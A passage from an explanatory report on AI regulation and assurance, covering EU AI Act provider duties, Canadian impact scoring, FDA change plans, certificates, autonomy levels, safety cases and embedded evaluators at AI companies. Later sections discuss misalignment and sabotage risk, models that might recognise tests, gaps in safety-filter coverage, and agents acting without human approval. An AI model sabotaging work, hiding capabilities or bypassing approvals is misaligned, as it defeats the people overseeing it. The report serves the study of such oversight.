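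| Giving a new provider documents and technical access | Does not arise | Nobody, if the company clearly ruled out high-risk use |

In the right-hand column, the customer is both provider and deployer. The software company stops being the provider of "that specific AI system" only, so it keeps its responsibilities to everyone else who bought the assistant.

In the last row, the customer has to document and assess a system that it did not build, and the company that built it may refuse to help. In practice, the customer will usually have to stop ranking applicants or buy a product made for ranking them.

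A separate paragraph of Article 25 requires suppliers whose systems or models form part of a high-risk system to agree in writing what help they will give. Schnurr notes that this paragraph has no exception for suppliers that ruled out high-risk use, so it is unclear whether the company's refusal frees it from this duty. The question matters more since the 2026 amendments, which allow fines for breaches of either paragraph.

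### When does a customer change the purpose?

Lawyers have not settled how much a customer must do before it becomes a provider. In an article that CEE Legal Matters republished, Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry calls the rule a potential "massive time bomb", because companies might become providers of high-risk systems without realising it. The article leaves open whether misuse by one employee would be enough. A provider that breaks the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

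Schnurr worries about setting the threshold too low. If staff rank candidates by hand but use a general assistant to summarise CVs or compare candidates' skills, it is unclear whether their employer has become a provider. Treating all such employers as providers could defeat the Act's aim of keeping duties proportionate to risk. The paper is part of a series by the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, and members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave the series support or input. Companies that sell or use general assistants would benefit from a high threshold, but the concern is reasonable, because an employer can't carry out a conformity assessment every time somebody pastes in a CV.

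Three versions of the example show where the line might fall:

- **One employee breaks the rules.** A personnel officer ranks forty CVs on a busy afternoon, against company policy. The company has not adopted a new purpose in any ordinary sense, and its best response is to stop the practice and review the forty decisions.
- **The department makes it routine.** Staff rank every batch of applicants this way and their manager knows. The company has written nothing down, but it is relying on the assistant for recruitment, and an authority would have good reason to treat it as the provider.
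- **The company builds a tool.** Its engineers connect the assistant to the applications inbox and add a template that returns a ranked shortlist. Schnurr treats a similar case as a clear change of purpose that makes the company a provider.

The definition of intended purpose supports a high threshold for a new classification, because it refers to what a provider specifies, and an employee who types a request isn't specifying a purpose. But if only a written specification counted, a company could rank thousands of applicants and avoid the duties by never putting the practice in writing. A test based on what the organisation decides or knowingly allows would prevent this without requiring a new classification each time an employee types a request.

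That test works badly for agents. Suppose a manager asks a more autonomous version of the assistant to fill a vacancy, and it ranks the applicants as one step. Neither the manager nor the software company chose to use it for ranking. Schnurr considers Article 25 poorly suited to systems whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour, and wants guidance on who is responsible in such cases.

The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, with more detail on when each of its three circumstances applies. It does not appear to have published them as of early December 2026.

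The software company should act if it learns that the customer is using the assistant to rank applicants. Learning this does not by itself change the assistant's classification. But if the company's support staff help the customer write a better prompt for ranking applicants, their advice is evidence that the company intends the assistant for that use after all.

### When an authority overrules the provider

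A rejected applicant might discover the ranking by asking the customer for a copy of their personal data. Anyone with grounds to think someone has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, which may then look at the software company as well as the customer.

The company avoided the high-risk class by claiming an exemption under Article 6(3) for interview scheduling and polishing appraisals. *Article 80* on the AI Act Service Desk tells the authority what to do if it has sufficient reason to doubt such a claim:

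1. It evaluates the classification against the conditions in Article 6(3) and the Commission's guidelines.
2. If it finds that the system is high-risk, it orders the provider to comply and sets a deadline for corrective action.
3. If the provider does not comply in time, it faces fines, and the authority can restrict the system or take it off the market.
4. If the provider misclassified the system in order to avoid the rules, it faces fines for that too.

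The authority's finding also affects the customer. Suppose the authority finds a webinar in which the company's sales staff showed how to rank applicants. Ranking was then already part of the intended purpose, so the customer did not change that purpose and is only a deployer. The customer and the company therefore have opposite interests in how broadly the authority reads the company's marketing.

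Article 80 covers only systems that a provider exempted under Article 6(3). If the company had dropped the two exempt functions and claimed that the assistant matched no listed use, the authority would have to rely on its general powers over AI systems that present a risk. Under those powers, an operator whose system breaks the rules has at most 15 working days to correct it.

Two regulators may be involved. Under the 2026 amendments, the Commission's AI Office supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, while national authorities supervise that provider's customers. If the software company trained its own model, the AI Office would judge the company and a national authority its customer, both over the same forty CVs. The national authority can ask the AI Office to act, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will.

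### Schemes in which the user classifies the use

Some governments avoid the argument over the seller's purpose by making the organisation that uses a system classify its own use.

The US Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21 (2025) requires federal agencies to identify "high-impact" AI. A use is high-impact when the system's output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, employment, health or critical infrastructure. Agencies must test high-impact uses before deployment, assess their effects and monitor them afterwards.

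If an agency uses an AI office assistant to rank applicants and interviews only the top ten, that use is high-impact, even if the seller's contract forbids it. Using the same software to summarise meetings in another office is not high-impact.

The words "principal basis" make the class depend on how much officials rely on the output, which can change even if the software stays the same. Suppose officials who read every application agree with the assistant's ranking in 70% of cases. A year later, they agree in 98% and spend two minutes on each application instead of fifteen. The shorter review time suggests that the ranking has become the real basis for the decision, though the assistant may also have improved. An agency that classified the use in the first month should review that classification.

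### Canada's score, worked through

Canadian federal departments must score their automated decision systems with a questionnaire. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the current version has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. The points for risk make up the raw impact score. A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points gets a discount of 15%:

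current score = raw score × 0.85, if mitigation is at least 80% of its maximum

current score = raw score, otherwise

The department divides the current score by 169 to get a percentage, which determines the impact level. Level I runs from 0% to 25%, Level II from 26% to 50%, Level III from 51% to 75% and Level IV from 76% to 100%. Higher levels bring stricter requirements in areas such as peer review and human involvement.

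Suppose a department uses a system to decide applications for a one-off heating grant, then extends it to monthly income support. The new decisions last longer, do more harm when wrong and require more personal data. The scores below are invented.

| Risk area | Maximum | Heating grant only | With income support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 10 | 12 |
| System | 17 | 8 | 8 |
| Algorithm | 15 | 7 | 7 |
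| Decision | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Impact | 52 | 20 | 30 |
| Data | 55 | 28 | 35 |
| **Raw score** | **169** | **76 (45%)** | **95 (56%)** |

The department has 50 of 77 mitigation points (65%), so it gets no deduction. The change of scope therefore moves the system from Level II to Level III, even though the scores for the system and the algorithm have not changed.

The department could avoid the higher level by raising its mitigation score to 62, which is just over 80%. The current score would then be 80.75 (95 × 0.85), or 48%, and the system would stay at Level II. With 61 points, the system would get no discount and be at Level III. A single point can therefore change the level, even if it comes from a measure that doesn't address the new risks of income support.

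The score reduction for mitigation is hard to get. In one of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, from an older version of the questionnaire, a system that helps officials manage their workload had a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29. Its current score was still 30, with no reduction. The system was already at Level I, which required no peer review and no notice to the people affected.

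Departments complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into production. They must also update it on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. The second round is important because departments must choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. On questions about risk, that option indicates the least risk, so an early score is likely to be too low.

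### Scoring each right separately

A total can also stay the same while one kind of harm gets much worse. A method that Alessandro Mantelero prepared for the European Commission's research directorate avoids this by rating the risk to each fundamental right separately, without using numbers, averaging the ratings or producing a total. Rijo (2026) explains in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* that the method rates each risk as low, medium, high or very high, based on the likelihood of harm, the number of people at risk, the severity and the difficulty of undoing the damage.

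Suppose a benefits office replaces one system with another. The old one posed a medium risk to four rights: equal treatment, data protection, social security and good administration. The new one uses less data and gives clearer reasons, so the risks to data protection and good administration fall to low. But it wrongly rejects many more disabled claimants, so the risk to equal treatment rises to very high. If an assessor scored the levels from 1 (low) to 4 (very high), both systems would average 2, but the separate ratings show that the office has to deal with the risk to equal treatment.

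The drawback of separate ratings is that the office can't use them alone to decide whether to go ahead. If one design poses a high risk to privacy and another a high risk to equal treatment, somebody has to choose between them and give reasons. Averaging the ratings would also have settled the choice, but nobody would have had to defend it.

The note containing the method, dated May 2026, advises researchers who apply for EU funding. It is not official guidance and does not mention the 2026 amendments to the AI Act. It is still useful to deployers who will have to assess effects on fundamental rights under Article 27 of the Act from December 2027. These are mainly public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. They must make the assessment before first using a high-risk system and update it if they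 find that something in it has changed, such as the groups of people affected.

### Approving changes in advance

The FDA lets the maker of a medical device get approval for some changes before making them. The maker submits a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell the device. The plan has three parts:

1. A description of the planned modifications.
2. A protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, with the results each one must achieve.
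3. An assessment of their benefits and risks, and of how the maker will control the risks.

If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the protocol and the device stays within its intended use.

Suppose a company sells software that finds wrist fractures on X-rays. Its plan allows retraining every quarter if the new version finds at least 92% of fractures and is no more than 2 percentage points worse for any age group. One new version finds 94% overall but is 4 points worse for patients over 70. The company can't release it under the plan, even though its overall detection rate has improved. Extending the software to ankles is also outside the plan, however well it performs.

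Article 43(4) of the AI Act uses the same idea, but with less outside scrutiny. The FDA reviews the plan before the device goes on sale, whereas providers of most Annex III systems carry out their own conformity assessment. A provider of hiring software can therefore decide for itself which future changes to allow and within what limits. A market surveillance authority may disagree only after the software has already ranked several thousand people.

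Neither arrangement deals well with systems that depend on each other. Schnurr describes a hospital in which one system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses that score to set the threshold for alarms afterwards. The maker of the first system recalibrates it under an approved plan, and its accuracy improves. Suppose it now puts 12% of patients in the high-risk group instead of 20%. In a hospital with 5,000 operations a year, the alarm would then go off less readily for 400 more patients, although nobody has changed or retested the alarm system. The hospital may be the only organisation that can see both systems, so it should test them together whenever either maker announces an update.

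### How often is often enough?

Few providers could fully reassess a system after every change. If a product changes every week and a full assessment takes 30 working days of staff time, the provider needs 1,560 days a year, or about seven full-time staff. A two-hour check of each update and two full assessments a year would take about 73 days. This approach depends on the quality of the two-hour check, which must at least cover whether the update affects the purpose, the users, the supervision, the tools or the limits in the plan.

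Small changes can also add up. Suppose a provider updates its hiring tool every month and treats an update as significant if it widens the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates by more than 1 percentage point. If each update widens the gap by half a point, none counts as significant, but after a year the gap has grown by 6 points. If the provider instead compared each version with the launch version, the third update would count as significant. Schnurr similarly suggests that regulators consider periodic checks on whether a series of minor updates has amounted to a substantial modification, but warns that these would raise compliance costs.

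Frequent reclassification causes other problems. Deployers need time to train supervisors and inform staff, and people affected by a decision need to know which rights they had at the time. A system that scores around 50% on Canada's scale could change level with every review. Providers may also delay improvements, as Schnurr fears, if each one might require more paperwork.

The AI Act's transition rule gives providers an incentive to avoid significant design changes. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, and the provider can keep selling new copies of the same model. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, 2 August 2030. A company that starts selling a hiring tool in November 2027 can therefore stay exempt by not redesigning it, even if a redesign would make it fairer.

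A provider or deployer that finds a higher risk should add safeguards immediately, while one that finds a lower risk can wait until the next scheduled review to remove any. Keeping safeguards longer than needed creates some unnecessary work, but delaying new ones leaves people exposed to a known risk. However, the immediate response should not always be to switch the system off. If the department that pays income support suspended its system on the day the score reached Level III, claimants might miss a month's rent. It would do better to have officials review the rejections while it completes the new assessment.

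## Stating what a certificate covers and how long it holds

When the department that pays income support finishes its new assessment, officials, claimants and courts will rely on the result, so they need to know exactly what the assessor examined. A certificate is a formal statement by an assessor that a system or organisation met stated requirements within a stated scope. Its text should answer four questions:

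- Which version of the system did the assessor examine, with which model, tools and safeguards?
- For which use?
- Under which conditions, including who supervises it?
- When does the evidence end?

A certificate can easily omit the conditions it covers. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) describes an agent that screened new customers at a Vietnamese bank during a trial run. It handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list because a faulty rule dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. A certificate based only on tests with English names could have been accurate but useless to that bank.

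### A product, an organisation or a claim

Certificates are one form of assurance, which means using evidence and argument to give others justified confidence that a claim about a system is true. The company that sells the office assistant could obtain three quite different certificates.

| What the assessor certifies | Example | What a customer still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| A product | Version 3 of the assistant meets the AI Act's requirements for ranking job applicants. | Whether version 4 does |
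| A management system | The company has working procedures for finding and controlling AI risks. | Whether the assistant is safe |
| A claim about behaviour | In 2,000 tests, the assistant never sent a letter without approval. | Whether the letters were any good |

ISO/IEC 42001 is the international standard for AI management systems. It covers how an organisation sets policies, assigns responsibility, assesses risks and corrects problems. A certificate usually runs for three years, with yearly audits in between, and a large company may hold one for a single department. If a brochure shows the certificate beside a picture of an AI assistant, customers may think an auditor tested the assistant, even though the auditor may never have used it.

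Good management should make good products more likely, but the evidence for this is thin. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues designed a process that examines both how an organisation builds a system and what the system does (*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, 2026). They tried it on a tool for tagging business documents and another for allocating housing help, and interviewed six experts. They found problems specific to each system. But they treat it as widely accepted that better procedures cause better results, and do not try to show it. A customer who can get only one kind of evidence should ask for test results on the product.

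In *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) describe certification as a legal rather than scientific assessment, in which an independent body checks whether a system complies with regulations. They found that most standards at the time had little or nothing on autonomy. A robot could therefore comply with such a standard without anyone having examined what it does unsupervised.

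### Who checks under the EU AI Act

Article 43 of the AI Act determines who carries out the conformity assessment of a high-risk system.

| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Annex III systems other than biometrics, such as hiring or credit scoring | The provider |
| Biometric systems, if the provider has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards | The provider or an outside body, as the provider chooses |
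| Other high-risk biometric systems | An outside body |
| Products under Annex I, such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own safety law requires |

A provider that assesses itself checks its quality management system and technical documentation against the Act. It also confirms that its development process and monitoring plans match the documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark. A hiring tool can therefore carry the mark even if nobody outside the company has tested it.

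The outside assessors, called notified bodies, examine the same material and can run their own tests if the provider's are not good enough. Under Article 44, their certificates last up to four years for Annex III systems and up to five for Annex I systems, and the provider can renew them after a reassessment. If a system stops meeting the requirements and the provider doesn't correct it in time, the body must restrict, suspend or withdraw the certificate.

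The certificate lasts four years, but it doesn't automatically cover every version of the system that the provider sells under the same name in that time. The provider must have the notified body assess any change that could affect the system's compliance or intended purpose.

The declaration that a provider signs does not expire, but the provider must keep it up to date. A face recognition system that an outside body has examined needs a new assessment within four years, but a hiring tool that only its maker has examined doesn't need one unless somebody substantially modifies it.

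Harmonised standards are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A system that follows one is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers, once the Commission has published the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal. As of early December 2026, the October standard on quality management appears to be the only standard written for the AI Act that has come out. Providers are still waiting for the others, on subjects such as risk management, data and cybersecurity. ISO/IEC 42001 is not a harmonised standard under the Act, so certification to it doesn't bring the presumption.

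The delay matters most for biometrics, because providers of biometric systems won't be able to choose self-assessment if the standards are not ready when the duties begin in December 2027.

### Certifying a maximum level of autonomy

The EU does not separately certify how much an agent may do without its user. Feng and colleagues propose an autonomy certificate for this purpose. It would state the highest level, on their scale of five user roles, at which an agent with given technical specifications can operate in a given environment. The specifications include the model, the prompts and the tools. A government agency, a non-profit organisation or a company could issue the certificate in the following steps:

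1. The developer writes an autonomy case, an argument with evidence that the agent behaves at a particular level and no higher.
2. The developer gives the issuer this case and a working agent, deployed privately for testing.
3. The issuer runs its own private tests.
4. If the results support the case, the issuer grants a certificate for that level. If they don't, the developer must revise the agent, the case or both.
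5. The developer stores the certificate with the agent's metadata, where other developers and agents can read it.
6. When the specifications or the environment change, the developer applies for renewal with an updated agent and case. The issuer can speed this up for minor changes.

Giving the agent a tool that edits a database, for example, would require renewing the certificate, because it adds situations in which the agent may need to ask for approval. Moving the agent from a document editor to a shared whiteboard would also require renewal.

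Such certificates would help assessors decide what to test. At levels 4 and 5 they could concentrate on long-term planning, and at levels 2 and 3 on whether the agent asks for feedback at the right time. Engineers could also use the certificates when combining agents. A team of only level 1 agents would achieve little, because every member would be waiting for instructions.

The difficult part of an autonomy case is showing that the system operates at no higher a level of autonomy than the certificate states. Suppose an agent pays invoices, and separate software blocks every payment until somebody approves it. An assessor can inspect and thoroughly test that software. If the model itself determines which payments are important enough to need approval, the assessor has to rely on samples. An agent that requests approval correctly in all of 3,000 test payments might still fail to request it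 as often as once in 1,000 payments (the upper end of a 95% confidence range). At 10,000 such payments a month, ten would go through without approval.

### When users set the level of approval

At Feng and colleagues' level 4, the user can specify before each task which actions need approval. A user who specifies none has moved the agent close to level 5, even though the developer has changed nothing. The coding agent has the same problem, because its user can turn on automatic approval and leave it running overnight.

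There are several ways to write a certificate for such an agent:

- **Certify the highest setting users can reach.** The coding agent gets level 5, because users can leave it to work unattended. This is accurate, but an agent with no approval settings at all would get the same certificate.
- **Certify each setting separately.** The agent shows its current level, such as 1 with approval of each action, 4 with automatic approval while a developer is on hand to help when it gets stuck, and 5 when it runs unattended. Customers learn more, but somebody has to check the display.
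- **Treat the approval setting as part of the specifications.** Turning on automatic approval then invalidates the certificate. In the earlier example, 34% of sessions in the twelfth month would have had no valid certificate.
- **Lock the approvals that matter most.** Users can let the agent edit an isolated copy freely, but they can't remove the approval needed to release code to customers.

Locking is the best choice when a few actions carry most of the risk, because the certificate then depends on something the provider controls. It suits an agent less well if harm could come from thousands of small actions, such as slightly misleading replies to customers.

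A locked approval step doesn't guarantee that a person is involved. Feng and colleagues define a user as a human or an AI, so the approver of a level 4 agent could be a second agent that approves everything. The certificate would be correct even though no human had seen the work. If the purpose is human control, the certificate has to require a human approver. Even then, it covers only what the software permits, not how carefully that person reads.

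### Keeping a safety case current

An autonomy case is modelled on a safety case, an evidence-based argument that a system is safe in a given operating context. A safety case sets out the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments and the scope within which they hold.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a similar structure. Its section on misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend, argues for eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. The report also lists ways the argument could be wrong. For example, relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale, or models might recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

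Any such argument starts to go out of date on the day of release. To keep it current, the provider can attach to each claim a measurement from live operation and a value at which the claim fails. An invented example for the coding agent might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence at release | Measurement in operation | The claim fails if |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent seldom damages customers' code. | 2 harmful changes in 5,000 test sessions | Harmful changes per 10,000 sessions | There are more than 10. |
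| A person approves every release. | Inspection of the approval software | Releases with no named approver | There is one. |
| The filter stops requests for malware. | 990 of 1,000 test requests blocked | Share of traffic that passes through the filter | It falls below 99.9%. |

The last row measures coverage, which a test of the filter's accuracy would miss. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a coverage failure. Anthropic deployed classifiers in May 2025 to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Until April 2026, those classifiers did not run on any traffic from the company's human feedback platforms, where about 50,000 people generated around 133 million exchanges. Accuracy tests of the classifiers could all have been correct during that time without revealing the gap.

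If a filter blocks 99% of the dangerous requests that reach it but only 90% of traffic passes through it, it stops about 89% of all dangerous requests (0.99 × 0.90), provided they are spread evenly across the traffic. If attackers know which route has no filter, they will all use it and the filter will stop none of their requests.

If customers stop reporting harmful changes, the recorded rate falls to zero and the coding agent appears to have become safer. The provider should therefore treat a claim as unsupported when the data behind it stop arriving. It should also name someone with the authority to restrict the product when a claim fails.

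### A finding that depends on limited ability

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low for its models as of July 2026. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities rather than strong safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

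The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions during Anthropic's review.

A simple formula shows why this finding cannot be carried over to the next model:

risk = P(tries) × P(able, if it tries) × P(not stopped, if able)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has a 10% chance of attempting serious sabotage, a 1% chance of being able to carry it out and a 50% chance of getting past the safeguards. Multiplying these gives a risk of 0.05%. If the next model has a 30% chance of being able to carry out the sabotage and the other two figures stay the same, the risk is 1.5%, thirty times higher. The safeguards work as well as before, but the first model's risk was low mainly because it was unlikely to be capable of the sabotage.

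A finding based on strong safeguards would last somewhat longer, since a company can keep the same safeguards for a new model. But a more capable model may be able to circumvent them, so somebody would have to test them again.

Jurkovic and colleagues published their review 97 days after the date the report covers, and by then Anthropic had released newer models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's own rating also rose from "very low" in February to "low" in August, according to The Next Web.

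In another review, METR tied its conclusion to a named model. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR agreed for Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. For example, Anthropic relied partly on a small staff survey, in which it counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed only because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated a key field. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's original evidence alone.

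A model can also pose a low risk and still belong to a higher class. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk in November, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which the risk rating alone would not show.

### Evaluators inside the companies

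Outside assessors have usually tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the July break-in at Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research does this kind of evaluation, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the timing supports it. A certificate for the finished model would not have covered the people at risk during the test.

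In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October, announced employee-like access for a METR team. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The arrangements below show how much this kind of access can vary.

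| Evaluator and company | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with employee-like access | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions. |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with scoped access to training, evaluations and internal deployment | Apollo Research can publicly explain the limits of its work. |
| Transluce at OpenAI | On-site staff for six weeks, reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment tests | Transluce will share its findings with OpenAI and the public. |

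Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasises the lack of a veto, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) points to the power to redact. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI's assessors, Apollo Research and Transluce, publish independently, but the company can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

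Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the company's pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the programme falls short of that promise.

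Redaction can matter as much as access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on a high-access assessment of how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

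The lighter October review, by contrast, appeared without redactions. So deeper access can produce a better-founded conclusion that readers are less able to check. An evaluator's right to disclose redactions helps because readers at least learn which findings they are taking on trust, whereas a report with undisclosed redactions would look complete.

### A model scope statement

A certificate's scope should fit on one page. The statement below is for the coding agent, and all its details are invented.

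| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| **System** | Version 4.2, with the language model and instructions supplied on 3 August 2026. Tools: read files, edit files, run tests, submit changes. |
| **Uses covered** | Professional developers fixing bugs in ordinary business software. Software for medical devices, vehicles and industrial machinery is not covered. |
| **Misuses tested** | Approving without reading. Telling the agent to switch off a security check that delays a release. Requests for malware, with the safeguards on. |
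| **Misuses not tested** | Attacks by someone who has the model's weights. Use alongside other companies' agents. |
| **Autonomy ceiling** | Level 4. Users may turn on automatic approval for an isolated copy of the code. A person must approve every release, and users can't switch this off. |
| **Evidence date** | Tests ended on 28 August 2026 and operating records on 31 October 2026. The certificate expires on 30 April 2027. |
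| **Monitoring duties** | Each month the provider reports harmful changes per 10,000 sessions, the share of sessions at each approval setting and the share of traffic that passes through the filter. Customers report harmful changes within five working days. |
| **Grounds for withdrawal** | A new model or tool that the assessor has not checked. More than 10 harmful changes per 10,000 sessions in a month. Any release without human approval. Two months without a monitoring report. |

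The row listing untested misuses may be the most useful to a buyer. A bank that plans to connect the agent to another company's agents can see at once that the agent needs further tests.

Grounds for withdrawal should be numerical where possible, because a provider and an assessor can argue for months about what counts as a "significant deterioration". The limits also have to suit the amount of data. Suppose the agent runs 20,000 sessions a month and causes 4 harmful changes per 10,000 sessions, or about 8 a month. Chance alone would push the count above the limit of 20 in about one month in 10,000. If the true rate rose to 15 per 10,000 sessions, the count would exceed the limit in about 96% of months.

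The limit would work badly for a provider with only 500 sessions a month. At the higher rate, the provider would see no harmful changes in nearly half of months, but a single one would put it over the limit. A small provider should add up its results over a longer period or rely more on staged tests.

### Narrow and broad certificates

A narrow certificate is easier to get right. Tuan and Sanyal propose one with a digital signature that ties it to exact versions of the agent's code, its model and the industry rules used to test it. A change to any of these invalidates the certificate. The agent can be deployed if it passes at least 95% of the test scenarios. If it passes between 80% and 95%, a human must decide whether to deploy it, and the system blocks deployment below 80%.

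A certificate that names the exact version can still rest on inadequate tests. An agent that passed 960 of 1,000 scenarios would get approval even if the 40 failures included every sanctions check. Tuan and Sanyal also want the tests to cover at least 95% of the applicable regulatory requirements. In their trial, the best method of generating tests covered 48.3% of a checklist of 125 requirements. They present the 95% as a design requirement they have yet to meet.

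Narrow certificates also go out of date quickly. If an assessment takes six weeks and the provider releases a new version every four, each certificate arrives two weeks after its version has been replaced. The assessor can start before release, but then the certificate fits the released version only if the provider changes nothing in the final weeks.

A broad certificate avoids this by covering future versions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes a similar approach, in which Anthropic argued that its assessment of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 also applied to future models within a specified scope. Customers and regulators can plan around such a statement, but the assessor has to justify a claim about models that nobody has tested.

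A certificate that covers "this model or a less capable one" is ambiguous when a model is better at some things and worse at others, which is how Anthropic described Model 2, an unreleased model, in comparison with Mythos 5. A model could be weaker overall and still be better at the one skill that matters. Score limits on named tests would be clearer, for example "any model that scores below 20% on this set of sabotage tasks", but a low score is reassuring only if the tests predict what a model will do outside them.

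Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that the science is ready to support such certificates when the risk is losing control of AI. Companies seldom make standardised claims that outsiders could cleanly verify or refute, and it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even for the coming months. This is a strong argument against broad certificates for the most capable models. It applies much less to a tool that checks bar membership numbers, because such a tool can fail in only a few familiar ways.

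How broad a certificate should be therefore depends mainly on what happens if it is wrong. An assessor could reasonably certify a year of minor updates to an assistant that drafts letters, if each new version passes a short fixed set of tests, because a bad letter is usually easy to correct. For an agent that can release code to a hospital's systems, the certificate should end whenever the model or its tools change, even if the hospital has to keep using the old version while it waits for the new assessment.
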